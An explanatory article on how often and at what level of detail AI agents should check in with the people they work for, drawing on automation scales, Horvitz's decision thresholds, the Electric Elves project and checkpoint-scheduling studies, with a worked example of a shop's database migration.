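# Choosing the level at which AI agents check in with humans

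## What a check-in is and the levels at which it can happen

An AI agent is a computer system, built around one or more AI models, that uses tools to carry out a task. It might edit files, run commands, browse websites or send messages, and a single task may take hundreds of these steps. The person who set the task usually needs a say during the work, so whoever builds or runs the agent has to decide when it stops and how much of the work the person reviews at each stop. If the agent stops before every command, the work is slow and the person soon stops reading the requests properly, which is known as approval fatigue. If it stops only at the end, it may have made an important decision hours earlier without anybody noticing.

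Researchers disagree about what counts as an agent. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent loosely as compound software that includes at least one AI model and takes actions in some environment. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, needed a stricter definition because they had to decide which products to catalogue. A product qualified only if it could reliably make at least three tool calls on its own from a high-level request, had write access to a computer, chose its own tools and coped with under-specified instructions. Thirty products met these conditions and others about reach and public availability.

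A tool call is a command that the agent sends to a program, file system, website or service. A check-in is any point at which the agent stops or reports so that a human can decide, correct or approve something. An agent escalates when it passes a decision to someone else instead of making it. A progress report is a check-in without escalation, since the agent has already decided. An agent can also escalate to another AI model that acts as a reviewer, which need not involve a human.

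### One job at five levels

Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to move the shop's customer records to a new database and email the customers about the change. This work can be described at five levels of abstraction, from the whole goal down to a single line of code.

| Level | How the work reads at that level |
|---|---|
| Goal | Move the customer records to the new database and email the customers. |
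| Plan | 1. Export the old records. 2. Set up the new database. 3. Load the records. 4. Remove duplicates. 5. Switch the shop's website over. 6. Email the customers. |
| Stage | Remove duplicates: where two records share an email address, treat them as one customer and keep the newer record. |
| Action | Delete 312 records from the customer table. |
| Tool call | `DELETE FROM customers WHERE id IN (SELECT id FROM dup_ids);` |

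Some of this shop's customers share an email address. For example, a married couple might order separately through one household account, or three people at a small firm might all use the office address. The agent's rule drops one spouse from the new database, along with their order history and any store credit, and the announcement is then addressed only to the other. The owner can restore the lost record for as long as the old database exists, but nobody can recall the emails.

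The owner had the best chance of catching this in the description of the stage, because only that description contains the decision that matters, which is to treat two people with one address as one customer. The plan contains only "remove duplicates", which any shop owner would want. The agent may not have looked at the data when it wrote that line, in which case it had no rule to disclose yet. The raw command deletes whatever is on a list called `dup_ids` without showing how a record got onto the list, so even an owner who reads database code fluently would learn very little from it. "Delete 312 records" helps slightly, because an owner who expected thirty duplicates might wonder about the number.

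A check-in can be at the right level and still be useless, as a message about the stage would be if it read only "Stage 4 complete: duplicates removed". The stage also isn't always the right level. In the email stage, the owner most needs to catch a single action, the send.

A small step can carry a large risk. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate ordinary software, treats how abstract an action is and how much authority it carries as related but distinct. A mouse click is about as low-level as an action gets, but it can confirm a destructive operation. A shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) can combine many small steps, which makes it easier to log and also makes each mistake more harmful. Tool calls therefore vary in how much they do. In the shop, one call reads a single record and another emails every customer.

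### Level, frequency and trigger

Setting up check-ins involves three separate choices, which people often combine when they say that an agent should check in more or less. The level of a check-in is how large a piece of work it concerns. Its frequency is how often the agent stops or reports. Its trigger is what sets it off, which can be a rule such as "any deletion of more than a hundred records", the end of a stage, the agent's own doubt, or an interruption by the owner.

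These can usually be chosen separately. An owner who wants to approve only the outgoing email has chosen check-ins at the level of an action, and will get exactly one. Another owner, who wants to see the plan every time the agent revises it, has chosen check-ins near the top of the table and might get a dozen. The choices do constrain each other somewhat. For example, the trigger "before every tool call" also fixes the level and means one check-in per step. But cutting the prompts from forty to four doesn't help the married couple if the remaining four still show raw commands.

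Check-ins also differ in what the agent needs from the human. Anthropic's documentation for developers who build agents on Claude describes two cases. The agent may need permission to use a tool, for instance to delete files, or it may need an answer to a clarifying question, such as which database to use for a new project. In both cases, the agent pauses until the person responds. The documentation distinguishes these pauses from the ordinary end of a turn, when Claude has finished and waits for the next message. A person can review the results at that point.

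In this design, a permission request gives the developer's application the name of the tool and the exact input. The request therefore starts at the lowest level in the table, and the developer has to add any explanation. The person can approve the call, change its input, approve it along with future matching calls, reject it with a reason, suggest an alternative, or redirect the agent. A clarifying question, by contrast, has no fixed level. Claude writes one to four questions, each with two to four options, and the application can add a box for a free-text answer.

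The shop's agent asks for permission when it says, "May I run this deletion?" It asks for clarification when it says, "Are two people who share an email address one customer?" It invites review when it finishes by reporting how many records it moved and how many emails it sent. An owner who approves the deletion has not answered the question about shared addresses, and may not realize there was one, because the request seemed to match what the owner wanted, which was to remove duplicates. Review might still reveal that the agent treated two customers as one, but only after the emails had been sent.

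Sometimes an agent lacks the tool it needs to ask the better question. Anthropic notes that its question tool is not currently available to subagents, the helper agents that do parts of a job for a main agent. If the main agent gave the duplicates to a subagent, the subagent could not use that tool to ask the owner about shared addresses, even if the case looked doubtful.

### Scales of automation

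Engineers were dividing decisions between people and machines long before language models. The best-known scale for this has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people control undersea vehicles from a distance. At level 1, the human does the work and makes the decisions. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 7, it acts and then has to report to the human, and at level 10, it acts without needing approval.

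In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens applied this kind of scale separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This was an improvement because a system can be highly automated in one function and barely in another, as when the shop's agent can read every customer record freely but must ask before deleting any.

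Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, pointed out that Sheridan's levels describe how the human and the machine relate to each other, but little of what each is doing. "Acts after approval" is the same level whether the human approved a whole mission or one turn of the rudder. The four functions help, but Miller regards them as a coarse way to sort tasks and thinks a hierarchy of tasks and subtasks would describe the work better.

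Miller therefore splits the level of automation into three dimensions:

- Abstraction is how high in the task hierarchy the handed-over task sits. A subordinate told "Get me to LAX on Monday" has more to decide than one told to book a non-stop flight through a particular website, plus a car and a hotel.
- Authority is how far the subordinate may go without the supervisor. Miller's grades run from full authority, through informing the supervisor, acting subject to override and acting only after approval, down to recommending, merely monitoring, and none.
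- Aggregation is how many resources the subordinate controls. An assistant who can commit $5,000 of company credit has more autonomy than one who needs approval for anything over $100.

Miller grants that these are not entirely independent. Authority has to apply to a task or a resource, and delegation without any authority saves nobody any work.

A machine's authority can vary within a single job, so its check-ins can too. Miller's example is a drone that must fly over a target and photograph it. The supervisor might require approval for getting the drone into the air, give it full authority over the flight to the target, accept only recommendations about the photograph, and ask for a report on the final step. A standing policy can also limit the machine's authority. If rules of engagement require a human to approve every weapons release, any task that involves a release needs approval,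 whatever freedom the machine has elsewhere.

Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, argue that this kind of delegation requires the supervisor and subordinate to share a task hierarchy. Without one, both can include the same step in the job but mean different things by it, as the shop's owner and the agent did with "remove duplicates."

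### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang apply the idea of levels to present-day agents. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. On this view, autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Their five levels correspond to five roles for the user, and each role needs its own controls. The last column of the table below applies the roles to the shop.

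| Role of the user | Controls the user has | Where the shared-address rule might surface |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Owns the workflow and does the long-term planning; the agent helps on request, or suggests actions and waits for approval | The owner works through the duplicates and runs into the couple |
| 2. Collaborator | Edits the plan directly, divides the tasks, sees the shared work and can take over at any time | In the shared work, if the owner looks, or in a task the owner kept |
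| 3. Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences, pauses the agent, requests changes and reruns; may have no way to take over | In a question, if the agent consults the owner at that stage |
| 4. Approver | Specifies in advance which actions need approval, supplies credentials, resolves blockers and signs off on consequential actions | Perhaps only as a request to delete 312 records |
| 5. Observer | Reads activity logs and can press an emergency off-switch | In the log, probably afterwards |

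Feng and colleagues expect back-and-forth communication to be most frequent and richest at the second-lowest level of autonomy, where the user is a collaborator, rather than at the lowest. The user at the lowest level is an operator, who is busy doing the work and calls on the agent when needed.

The roles describe well what a person can do once a decision reaches them, but they don't determine which decisions do, as the worked example in the same essay shows. A user asks an agent for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. With the user as approver, the agent chooses the research questions and datasets without asking. It interrupts for login details, for an API key (a password that one program uses with another), and to confirm that the report will be a casual, bullet-pointed document. The agent therefore asks the user about the bullet points but not the datasets,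 even though the choice of dataset could change the report's conclusions and the bullet points could not. This behavior is consistent with the definition of level 4. Feng and colleagues list as open questions when an agent should consult its user, and how it can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

An overall level is still useful for coarse sorting. Staufer and colleagues, for example, required at least level 2 for entry to their catalogue. The level is less reliable as a description of a product, because one product can cover nearly the whole scale. The website of the AI Agent Index (2025) places chat agents at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 to 5. Enterprise agents, which companies configure to run business processes, sit at levels 1 to 2 while someone designs the workflow and at levels 3 to 5 once it is running.

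A little evidence also suggests that people who run such systems prefer a mixture. *Designing by Degree* describes three ways of dividing work between a crew and an uncrewed naval vessel: delegate tasks uniformly, delegate goals uniformly, or use different levels of automation at different stages of the decision cycle. Domain experts judged that the mixed pattern best matched operational, regulatory and technological realities. This is expert opinion about one use case, not a test of performance, but the mixed pattern fits the shop as well. A sensible owner might let the agent export and load the records freely, but want to be asked what counts as a duplicate and insist on approving the email before it goes out. The owner would then be an observer for the first task, a consultant for the second and an approver for the third.

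## A single decision: act, ask or hold back

When the shop's agent reaches the duplicate customers, it can go ahead, ask the owner, or leave them alone. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, set out a rule for choosing among these options, and recent work on AI agents still uses the same basic idea. Interface designers were then arguing over whether to build software agents that would watch what users did and help automatically, or better menus and displays that would let people easily do things themselves. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the program can take the next step, so the program needs a way to tell when to take it.

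### LookOut

Horvitz built the rule into LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email and calendar program, Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something or look at the calendar. The estimate came from a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories. The classifier was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

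If the probability was high enough, LookOut searched the message for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment, which the user could correct and save. At a lower probability, it asked first. In one mode, an animated character appeared and asked aloud whether the user wanted an appointment, and the user could answer "sure" or "go away". If nobody answered, the character made an apologetic gesture and vanished. When the probability was lower still, LookOut did nothing, but a user who wanted help could click its icon.

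LookOut also delayed its offers to avoid interrupting people who were still reading. Horvitz measured how long several users spent on a message before turning to the calendar, and found that this time rose with message length along an S-shaped curve. LookOut used the curve to set the delay.

### The two thresholds

The rule needs a utility for each possible outcome, which is a number between 0 and 1 for how good that outcome is for the user. Suppose first that the program can only act or do nothing. The user either wants the action or doesn't, so there are four outcomes. Let p be the probability that the user wants the action. The expected utility of acting is then p times the utility of a wanted action, plus (1 − p) times the utility of an unwanted one. The expected utility of doing nothing works the same way. Plotted against p, each is a straight line, and the program should act only when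 p is above the point where the lines cross:

p* = a / (a + b)

Here a is what the user loses when the program acts and shouldn't have, and b is what the user loses when it does nothing and should have acted.

The threshold depends on the circumstances. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted calendar window is more of a nuisance, so a rises and the program should be surer before it acts. A bigger screen lowers the threshold because the window covers less of the user's work. The threshold also falls when the user is in a hurry, because missing out on help is then worse.

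Horvitz then adds the option of asking. A needless question usually bothers people less than a needless action, but asking before a wanted action is slower than doing it. Asking is therefore usually best in the middle of the range, so there are two thresholds instead of one. The table below gives an example with invented utilities.

| Option | User wants the action | User doesn't want it | Expected utility |
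|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 | p |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.1p |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.5p |

If the program could not ask, it should act whenever p is above 0.6. When it can ask, the line for asking crosses the line for doing nothing at p = 1/6 and the line for acting at p = 8/9. The program should therefore do nothing when p is below about 0.17, ask when p is between 0.17 and 0.89, and act when p is above 0.89.

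Suppose the user is busy and an interruption lowers both utilities for asking by another 0.1. The range of p in which asking is best shrinks to about 0.33 to 0.78. At p = 0.8 the program used to ask, and now it acts without asking. This is right only if being busy doesn't also make an unwanted action worse. If the extra reduction is more than 0.26, asking is never the best option, because its biggest advantage is at p = 0.6, where it is worth 0.86 before the reduction and the other two options are each worth 0.6.

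The upper threshold matters most for irreversible actions. In the example, asking first improves the outcome by 0.8 if the action is unwanted and worsens it by 0.1 if it is wanted. This 8 to 1 ratio gives a threshold of 8/9. For the shop's email to every customer, the ratio might be 100 to 1, in which case the agent should send the email without asking only if it is more than 99% sure the owner wants it sent.

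All of this assumes that somebody knows the utilities, that the person's answer is correct and arrives in time, and that each decision can be made separately from the others. These assumptions were fairly reasonable for calendar appointments, but each can fail when an agent is doing a long job.

### Doing less when unsure

The eighth of Horvitz's twelve design principles bears directly on the level of a check-in. Horvitz recommends matching the precision of the service to the program's uncertainty, preferring "doing less" but doing it correctly. For example, if an email suggested meeting "later in the week", LookOut could pick Thursday at ten, but it would probably be wrong and the user would have to undo the appointment. When LookOut couldn't identify a day and time, it looked for the most relevant day, week or month and opened the calendar there. A view of the whole week is much more likely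 to be right, and the user only has to pick the slot.

This was an early rule for choosing a level as well as a moment. It adds an option between acting and asking, in which the program does the part of the job it is sure about and leaves the rest to the person. The shop's agent could merge records that match on name, phone number and email address, then list the couples and the small firm for the owner to look at. This helps less than merging everything correctly, but it does almost no harm if the agent is wrong about what a duplicate is.

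LookOut fell back on the week view when its search for a date failed; Horvitz didn't calculate utilities for different degrees of precision. In *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (2007), Horvitz described the more general problem of how a system should split a task into subproblems and work out which suit the machine and which suit the person, and listed it among the hard problems the field still had to solve.

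### Where the numbers come from

Users could change LookOut's default utilities, or skip them and set the two thresholds directly. Setting thresholds is easier, but a threshold still implies something about utilities. An owner who tells an agent to ask unless it is 95% sure has implied that asking first does 19 times as much good when the action is unwanted as it does harm when the action is wanted, a ratio few people would give if asked.

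General-purpose agents also face decisions for which nobody has set utilities or thresholds. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to do much of the calculation at the time of the decision. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. For each question it could ask, it simulates the possible answers and estimates how much knowing the answer would improve its choice on average. This improvement is the value of information. The agent subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's value and asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no question's value exceeds its penalty.

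In the earlier example, with p = 0.6, the agent can get an expected utility of at most 0.6 without asking. If it knew what the user wanted, it would act 60% of the time for a utility of 1 and do nothing 40% of the time for a utility of 0.9, which averages 0.96. The answer therefore adds 0.36, and the agent should ask if asking reduces utility by less than that.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on medical diagnosis, flight recommendations, online shopping and an animal guessing game. They compared it with simpler policies, such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold. Without any tuning, it matched or beat the best-tuned of these policies in 18 of 20 conditions. It also adjusted to the stakes, asking for longer when a correct diagnosis was worth 10 points than when a correct animal guess was worth 1, with the same penalty per question.

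The value-of-information agent did less well when the penalty for asking was high. In tests with Gemini-2.5-Flash, with a penalty of 0.20 per question, the best policy was to ask nothing and score zero, but the agent asked questions and scored −0.96. The method also depends on the model's own probability estimates, which were reasonably accurate for animals and less so for diseases. The experimenters set the rewards and the penalty for each question, whereas an agent working for a real shop owner would have to find out, or guess, how much the owner minds losing a customer's order history.

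Another approach replaces the utilities with a limit on mistakes. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, take the cases in which help would have improved the agent's result and measure how often the agent went ahead alone. They call this the missed-support error. The agent's owner or deployer sets a maximum, such as 5%, and the agent should then make as few requests as it can within that limit.

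Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best policy is again a threshold, this time on the probability that help would improve the result. Their model penalizes every request equally, so the agent should ask where help is most likely to make a difference. This is different from asking whenever the agent is unsure, because asking is pointless if the owner knows nothing about the matter either.

An agent that doesn't ask never finds out whether the answer would have helped, so Kiyani and colleagues make it ask at random in a small share of the cases below the threshold. If one of these random requests is useful, the threshold drops and the agent asks more often. If a request above the threshold is useful, the threshold rises slightly. They prove that over many decisions this keeps the error close to or below the chosen limit, even if the agent is poor at estimating when help is useful, though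 poor estimates lead to more requests.

The experiments also show that some models are bad at judging when to ask for help. On medical diagnoses, Qwen-2.5-7B asked for more information in 23% of cases. More information would have improved the result in only 11%, and the model failed to ask in 71% of those. Gemini-2.5-Flash asked for help with 65% of a set of mathematics problems, although help improved its answer on only 4%. For all twelve combinations of model and task, a version of the method that learned from feedback made fewer requests than the model did on its own, while missing useful help at the same rate. The models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so current agents may judge better.

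The bigger limitation for an owner is that the formula counts every miss equally, whether the agent fails to ask how to greet customers or fails to ask before sending an email that can't be taken back. Kiyani and colleagues leave to future work a graded measure of how much help is worth. In the meantime, an owner could set a stricter limit for irreversible actions, but that again requires a rough judgment about utilities.

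### When the answer is wrong or doesn't come

In the worked example, the utilities for asking are 0.9 and 0.8. Each is the utility of the best available outcome minus 0.1 for the interruption, so the example assumes that the person always answers correctly. If the person is instead wrong one time in ten, the utilities for asking fall to 0.84 and 0.71, and the range in which the agent should ask shrinks to between about 0.30 and 0.82. Doubling the penalty for the interruption would have nearly the same effect.

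Someone who approves everything without reading it, as tired reviewers tend to, is much worse. The agent then does what it would have done without asking, but with a 0.1 penalty for the interruption, so asking this person is worse than acting at every value of p. If the agent's designer still assumes the answers are reliable, the agent will keep asking and everyone will wrongly think that somebody is checking.

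The person may also not answer at all. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, encountered this problem with Electric Elves, a system of software assistants for a research group at the University of Southern California. Adjustable autonomy means that an agent changes how much it decides for itself as the situation changes, often by transferring control of a decision to a person. Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008), in *Electric Elves*, recall that the project began as research on coordination among software agents, and that adjustable autonomy was one of several problems they had not anticipated.

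Each member of the group had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a presentation. In the first version, Friday learned from its user's past choices what to do and when to ask. If it had learned to ask, it waited for an answer, however long that took. Meanwhile the other people sat in the meeting room without knowing whether the user was coming. The researchers added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday decided for itself. This helped, but once the agents were running all day, Scerri and colleagues recorded some serious failures:

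- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalized too far from past examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- A third postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- A fourth volunteered its user for a presentation that the user didn't want to give, also after a timeout.

A time limit alone was therefore a poor fix. Friday had asked because it didn't know the answer, and the limit forced it to decide after five minutes without a reply, when it still didn't know. The 50 postponements were a different mistake. Each was reasonable by itself, but one longer postponement would have bothered people much less.

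Scerri and colleagues concluded that the agent should plan a sequence of moves, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy, instead of choosing once between asking and acting. For example, H(5)A means the human has five minutes to decide, after which the agent decides. The agent can also include a move that allows more time for the decision, such as telling everyone the meeting will start 15 minutes late. To compare strategies, the agent needs to know how good each party's decision would be, how likely the person is to reply by a given moment, how much time a postponement would add, and how much harm waiting and postponing would each do.

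Two of their results are useful well beyond meetings. The agent should take a decision back once the expected loss from waiting longer outweighs the benefit of the person's better judgment. Postponing helps most when the chance of a reply is neither very high nor very low, because a person at their desk will probably answer soon anyway, and a person on a long flight won't answer even with an extra 15 minutes.

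Friday's users took about five minutes on average to reply at a workstation, and about an hour on a handheld device. The researchers used figures like these, with rough estimates for the costs, to calculate the expected utility of several strategies:

| Situation | Decide alone | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
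| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user in office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The huge negative numbers come from assuming that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so their exact size means little. Comparing the other columns is more informative. Asking is clearly worthwhile when the user is in the office. When the user is away and the meeting is large, asking is no better than the agent deciding alone, because a reply probably won't come in time.

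The second version of Friday planned ahead in this way, using a Markov decision process, a standard method for choosing a series of actions when their results are uncertain. The researchers also penalized repeated postponements so heavily that Friday could never postpone a meeting more than three times. The agents monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months, and after the change they never repeated the serious mistakes. The remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking a few minutes too early. The builders were reporting on a system in their own office and had no comparison group, but the improvement is fairly convincing because the earlier version had failed in the same office. As a side effect, some users started arriving early for meetings in case their agent decided they were late and postponed them.

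When the researchers increased the penalty for rescheduling, the number of situations in which Friday would ask first rose and then fell. If the penalty was small, a mistake didn't matter much and Friday decided for itself. If it was very large, Friday could be confident that it shouldn't reschedule.

Users could also override the calculation with rules. Some forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime, and users could require Friday to ask in certain situations, such as the last five minutes before a meeting. Such a rule may be easier to state than a utility, and Friday would follow it even if its utility estimates were wrong.

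By the same reasoning, the shop's agent should probably postpone the email if the owner is asleep. Delaying the announcement by a day would do little harm, and the owner will almost certainly reply in the morning. Waiting with the website half switched over would do much more harm, so the agent should ask about duplicates before it starts the switch.

### Decisions that affect each other

LookOut could treat each email as a separate decision because a wrong guess about one appointment rarely changed the next. An agent's decisions are more connected, and the reason to stop may arise only after the work starts. *AgentAbstain* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether agents recognize when they shouldn't act. In 37% of its 263 pairs of tasks, the problem emerges only once the agent is using its tools. An agent that applied Horvitz's rule only once, on reading the request, would miss these problems,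 so agents have to apply the rule again as they learn more. Spacing those check-ins over a long task is a harder problem.

Several decisions can also depend on the same mistaken belief. Suppose the shop's agent plans to delete 312 records and is 95% sure, for each one, that it belongs to the same person as the record it will keep. With the utilities in the worked example, the agent should act without asking whenever it is more than 89% sure, so it deletes all 312. About 16 of those deletions will be wrong. Asking the owner about every pair would prevent these errors and add about 14 to total utility, but the 312 interruptions, at 0.1 each, would subtract about 31. The agent is therefore right not to ask when each pair is considered separately.

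But the agent could ask the owner once whether two people who share an email address are one customer. If the owner says no, and the agent can then sort the pairs correctly by comparing names, this question brings the same gain of 14, minus 0.1 for asking. The owner and the utilities are the same as before. The agent just has to notice that it is making one decision 312 times, and ask about that decision instead of the individual records.

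## Spacing check-ins over a long task

Horvitz's rule deals with one decision at a time, but the steps of a long task build on each other. If the shop's agent exports the old records incorrectly, everything it loads afterwards is wrong too. An owner who notices only at the end has to find the bad step, explain the mistake and wait while the agent redoes the rest. More frequent checks limit how much work one error can spoil, but every check takes time even when nothing is wrong.

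Computer scientists faced a similar problem with long-running programs that might crash. Such a program can save its state at checkpoints, so that a crash destroys only the work since the last save, but saving takes time. *On the Optimum Checkpoint Selection Problem* gives an algorithm for choosing where to save in a sequence of tasks. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) ask much the same question about agents. In their paper, a checkpoint is a place where the agent stops and a person confirms that the work so far is correct.

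### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

Zhou and colleagues began by watching eight people supervise three existing agents on tasks such as booking a trip, filling a grocery cart and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. On most tasks, the participants checked the work only at the end, and seven of the eight disliked this. Six said that being able to take control at any moment didn't help much, because they still didn't know when to look. Checking every step wasn't popular either, and one participant said they would "rather do it myself".

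When something went wrong, most participants followed the same routine. They looked at the result and saw that it was wrong (confirmation). They inspected the steps in order until they found the first bad one (diagnosis). They then told the agent how to fix it (correction), and the agent repeated that step and everything after it (redo).

The model assigns a time to each part of this routine and searches for the checkpoints that minimize the expected total time. Each step has its own probability of being correct. Once the agent makes a mistake, all later steps count as wrong until somebody fixes it, and nobody knows about the mistake until the next check.

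Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. Let V(j) be the least expected time needed to finish the task from a confirmed step j. If every step takes equally long to inspect and redo, the expected time from i to the end of the task is:

T(i, j) = C + P × V(j) + Σ Q(m) × [(m − i) × D + K + (j − m + 1) × R + V(m − 1)]

The sum runs over every step m between i + 1 and j, since any of them could be the first to go wrong. The terms are as follows:

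- C is the time the user takes to confirm whether the work is right at step j.
- P is the probability that all the steps from i + 1 to j are correct, which is the product of their accuracies. In that case, only V(j) remains.
- Q(m) is the probability that step m is the first mistake, so the steps before it are right and m is wrong.
- (m − i) × D is the diagnosis time. The user starts from the last confirmed step and inspects one step after another as far as m.
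- K is the time the user takes to explain the correction.
- (j − m + 1) × R is the time the agent takes to redo step m and the steps after it, up to j.
- V(m − 1) is the expected time to finish from the last correct step. The repaired step can fail again, with the same probability as before.

The formula leaves out the time the agent needs to do everything once, because that time is the same for every schedule. Zhou and colleagues also drop K when they compare schedules, since the user has to correct every error eventually.

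Dynamic programming finds the best schedule by solving smaller parts of the problem first. The last step must end with a check, so V is zero after it. With one step left, the only option is to run that step and check. With two steps left, the agent can check after the first step or after both, and the program has already calculated how long the rest of the task takes from each stopping point. It continues backwards, storing the best next checkpoint for every step. A 16-step task has only 136 combinations of start and next checkpoint, so a computer can solve it almost instantly.

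### Two steps and five steps

Take a task with two steps, each 90% accurate. Confirming, inspecting and redoing a step each take one minute, and correction time is zero. With one step left, the user spends a minute confirming. There is a 10% chance of an error, which adds a minute of diagnosis, a minute of redoing and another attempt:

V(1) = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 1 + V(1)), so V(1) = 1.2 / 0.9 ≈ 1.33

If the user checks each step, the task consists of two such stretches and takes 2.67 minutes. If the user checks only at the end, the first mistake could be in either step:

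V(0) = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 2 + V(0)) + 0.09 × (2 + 1 + 1.33), so V(0) = 1.69 / 0.9 ≈ 1.88

A mistake in the first step needs one inspection and two redone steps, while a mistake in the second needs two inspections and one redone step. Checking only at the end is clearly better here, because the user usually finds nothing wrong and has saved a check. When each step is right only half the time, the order reverses:

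| Accuracy per step | Check each step | Check only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.00 | 8.50 |
| 61.8% | 5.71 | 5.71 |
| 90% | 2.67 | 1.88 |
| 99% | 2.06 | 1.08 |

In their own example, Zhou and colleagues use five steps with accuracies of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, with each time again set to 1. Under the formula, the best schedule is to check after step 2 and again at the end, which takes an expected total time of 7.5, compared with 9.0 for checking every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end. The early check helps because the first two steps contain an error about half the time, and without the check the agent would build three more steps on that error.

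The printed schedule also has a check after step 3, which these inputs don't justify. Once step 2 is confirmed, stopping after step 3 takes the user 3.72 on average, while going straight to the end takes 3.22. This leaves some doubt about whether the schedules in the experiment were exactly optimal, though it doesn't affect the measured times.

### The experiment

Zhou and colleagues recruited 48 people from a university to supervise simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and the cooking game Overcooked. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps. The researchers fixed the time for each step and planted errors based on real failures, such as failing to replace an out-of-stock item or taking a tomato instead of an onion. Each participant did each kind of task twice, once with the model's intermediate checkpoints and once with a single check at the end.

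Intermediate checks reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.54%). The saving was 17% for shopping, 7% for image editing and 16% for Overcooked. Participants spent more time confirming, but saved more than that on diagnosing and redoing. Each confirmation was 38% shorter because there were fewer steps to think about.

Almost all of the benefit came in tasks with early errors. Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the error was near the start and by about 2% when it was in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error was near the end.

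The average probably overstates the saving for agents like these, because every pair of trials in the comparison contained an error. At the per-step accuracies the researchers used to set the checkpoints (87.5% to 93%), roughly a third of real runs would have no errors, and in those runs the extra checks would only have taken time.

Thirty-nine of the 48 participants (81%) preferred intermediate checks, seven preferred a single check at the end, and two had no preference. Most also disagreed that the checks disrupted their work. Participants chose between only these two options, so we can't tell whether people would prefer these checkpoints to alternatives such as stopping after every stage. Some participants wanted few checks on tasks they considered trivial, such as shopping, even though the shopping agent was the least accurate.

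The appendix compares the model's schedule with random ones. In each random schedule, every step had the same chance of becoming a checkpoint, and the researchers varied this chance to produce anywhere from about one check per task to a check at every step. They averaged 5,000 simulated runs for each setting. In all three domains, total time was high with very few checks, fell as checks became more frequent, and then rose again. The model's schedule was slightly faster than the best random one, which had the same number of checkpoints. When the steps are equally reliable, then, getting the number of checks roughly right seems to matter much more than placing each one perfectly.

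The placement of check-ins matters more when reliability varies between steps. In another simulation, Zhou and colleagues used a 16-step task in which four steps in the middle were each 75% accurate and the rest were 90% or 95% accurate. More of the model's checks fell among the less accurate steps. The best interval between checks was also longer when confirming took more time, or when diagnosing or redoing work took less.

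The time a user needs to diagnose an error depends partly on the level at which the agent presents its work. Participants found long lists of low-level steps hard to search, and Zhou and colleagues suggest grouping steps into larger chunks. If an error makes everything after it wrong, a user can inspect the middle of the run to see which half contains the first mistake, then repeat within that half. This takes about four inspections for 16 steps, while a step-by-step search can take 16. A good description of the stages could therefore let the agent go longer between check-ins.

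### Longer intervals for better agents

Agents have become more accurate since the trial runs behind these numbers, and in the model, higher accuracy means fewer checks. For a 16-step image-editing task, the best schedule has a check at nearly every step when accuracy is 70% or lower. The number of checks drops quickly above 80%, and at 99% only the final check remains.

For longer tasks, there is a simple formula. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, consider an agent that checks its work every k steps and, if the check finds an error, throws away the whole stretch and repeats it. If each step fails with a small probability ε, and a check costs as much as c steps, the best interval is approximately:

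k ≈ √(c / ε)

Because of the square root, an agent that makes a hundredth as many errors should go about ten times as long between checks. The table uses the exact version of the formula, which gives somewhat shorter intervals when errors are common.

| Error rate per step | Best interval if a check costs 1 step | Best interval if a check costs 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 steps | 6 steps |
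| 1% | 9 or 10 steps | 27 steps |
| 0.1% | 31 steps | 95 steps |

As the agent becomes more reliable, each remaining error wastes more work. In the middle column, an error forces the agent to repeat 3 steps when it fails 10% of the time, and 31 when it fails 0.1% of the time. The extra work from checks and repeats combined still falls, from 83% to 6%. But an owner who has gone months without an error should expect the next one to waste a lot of work.

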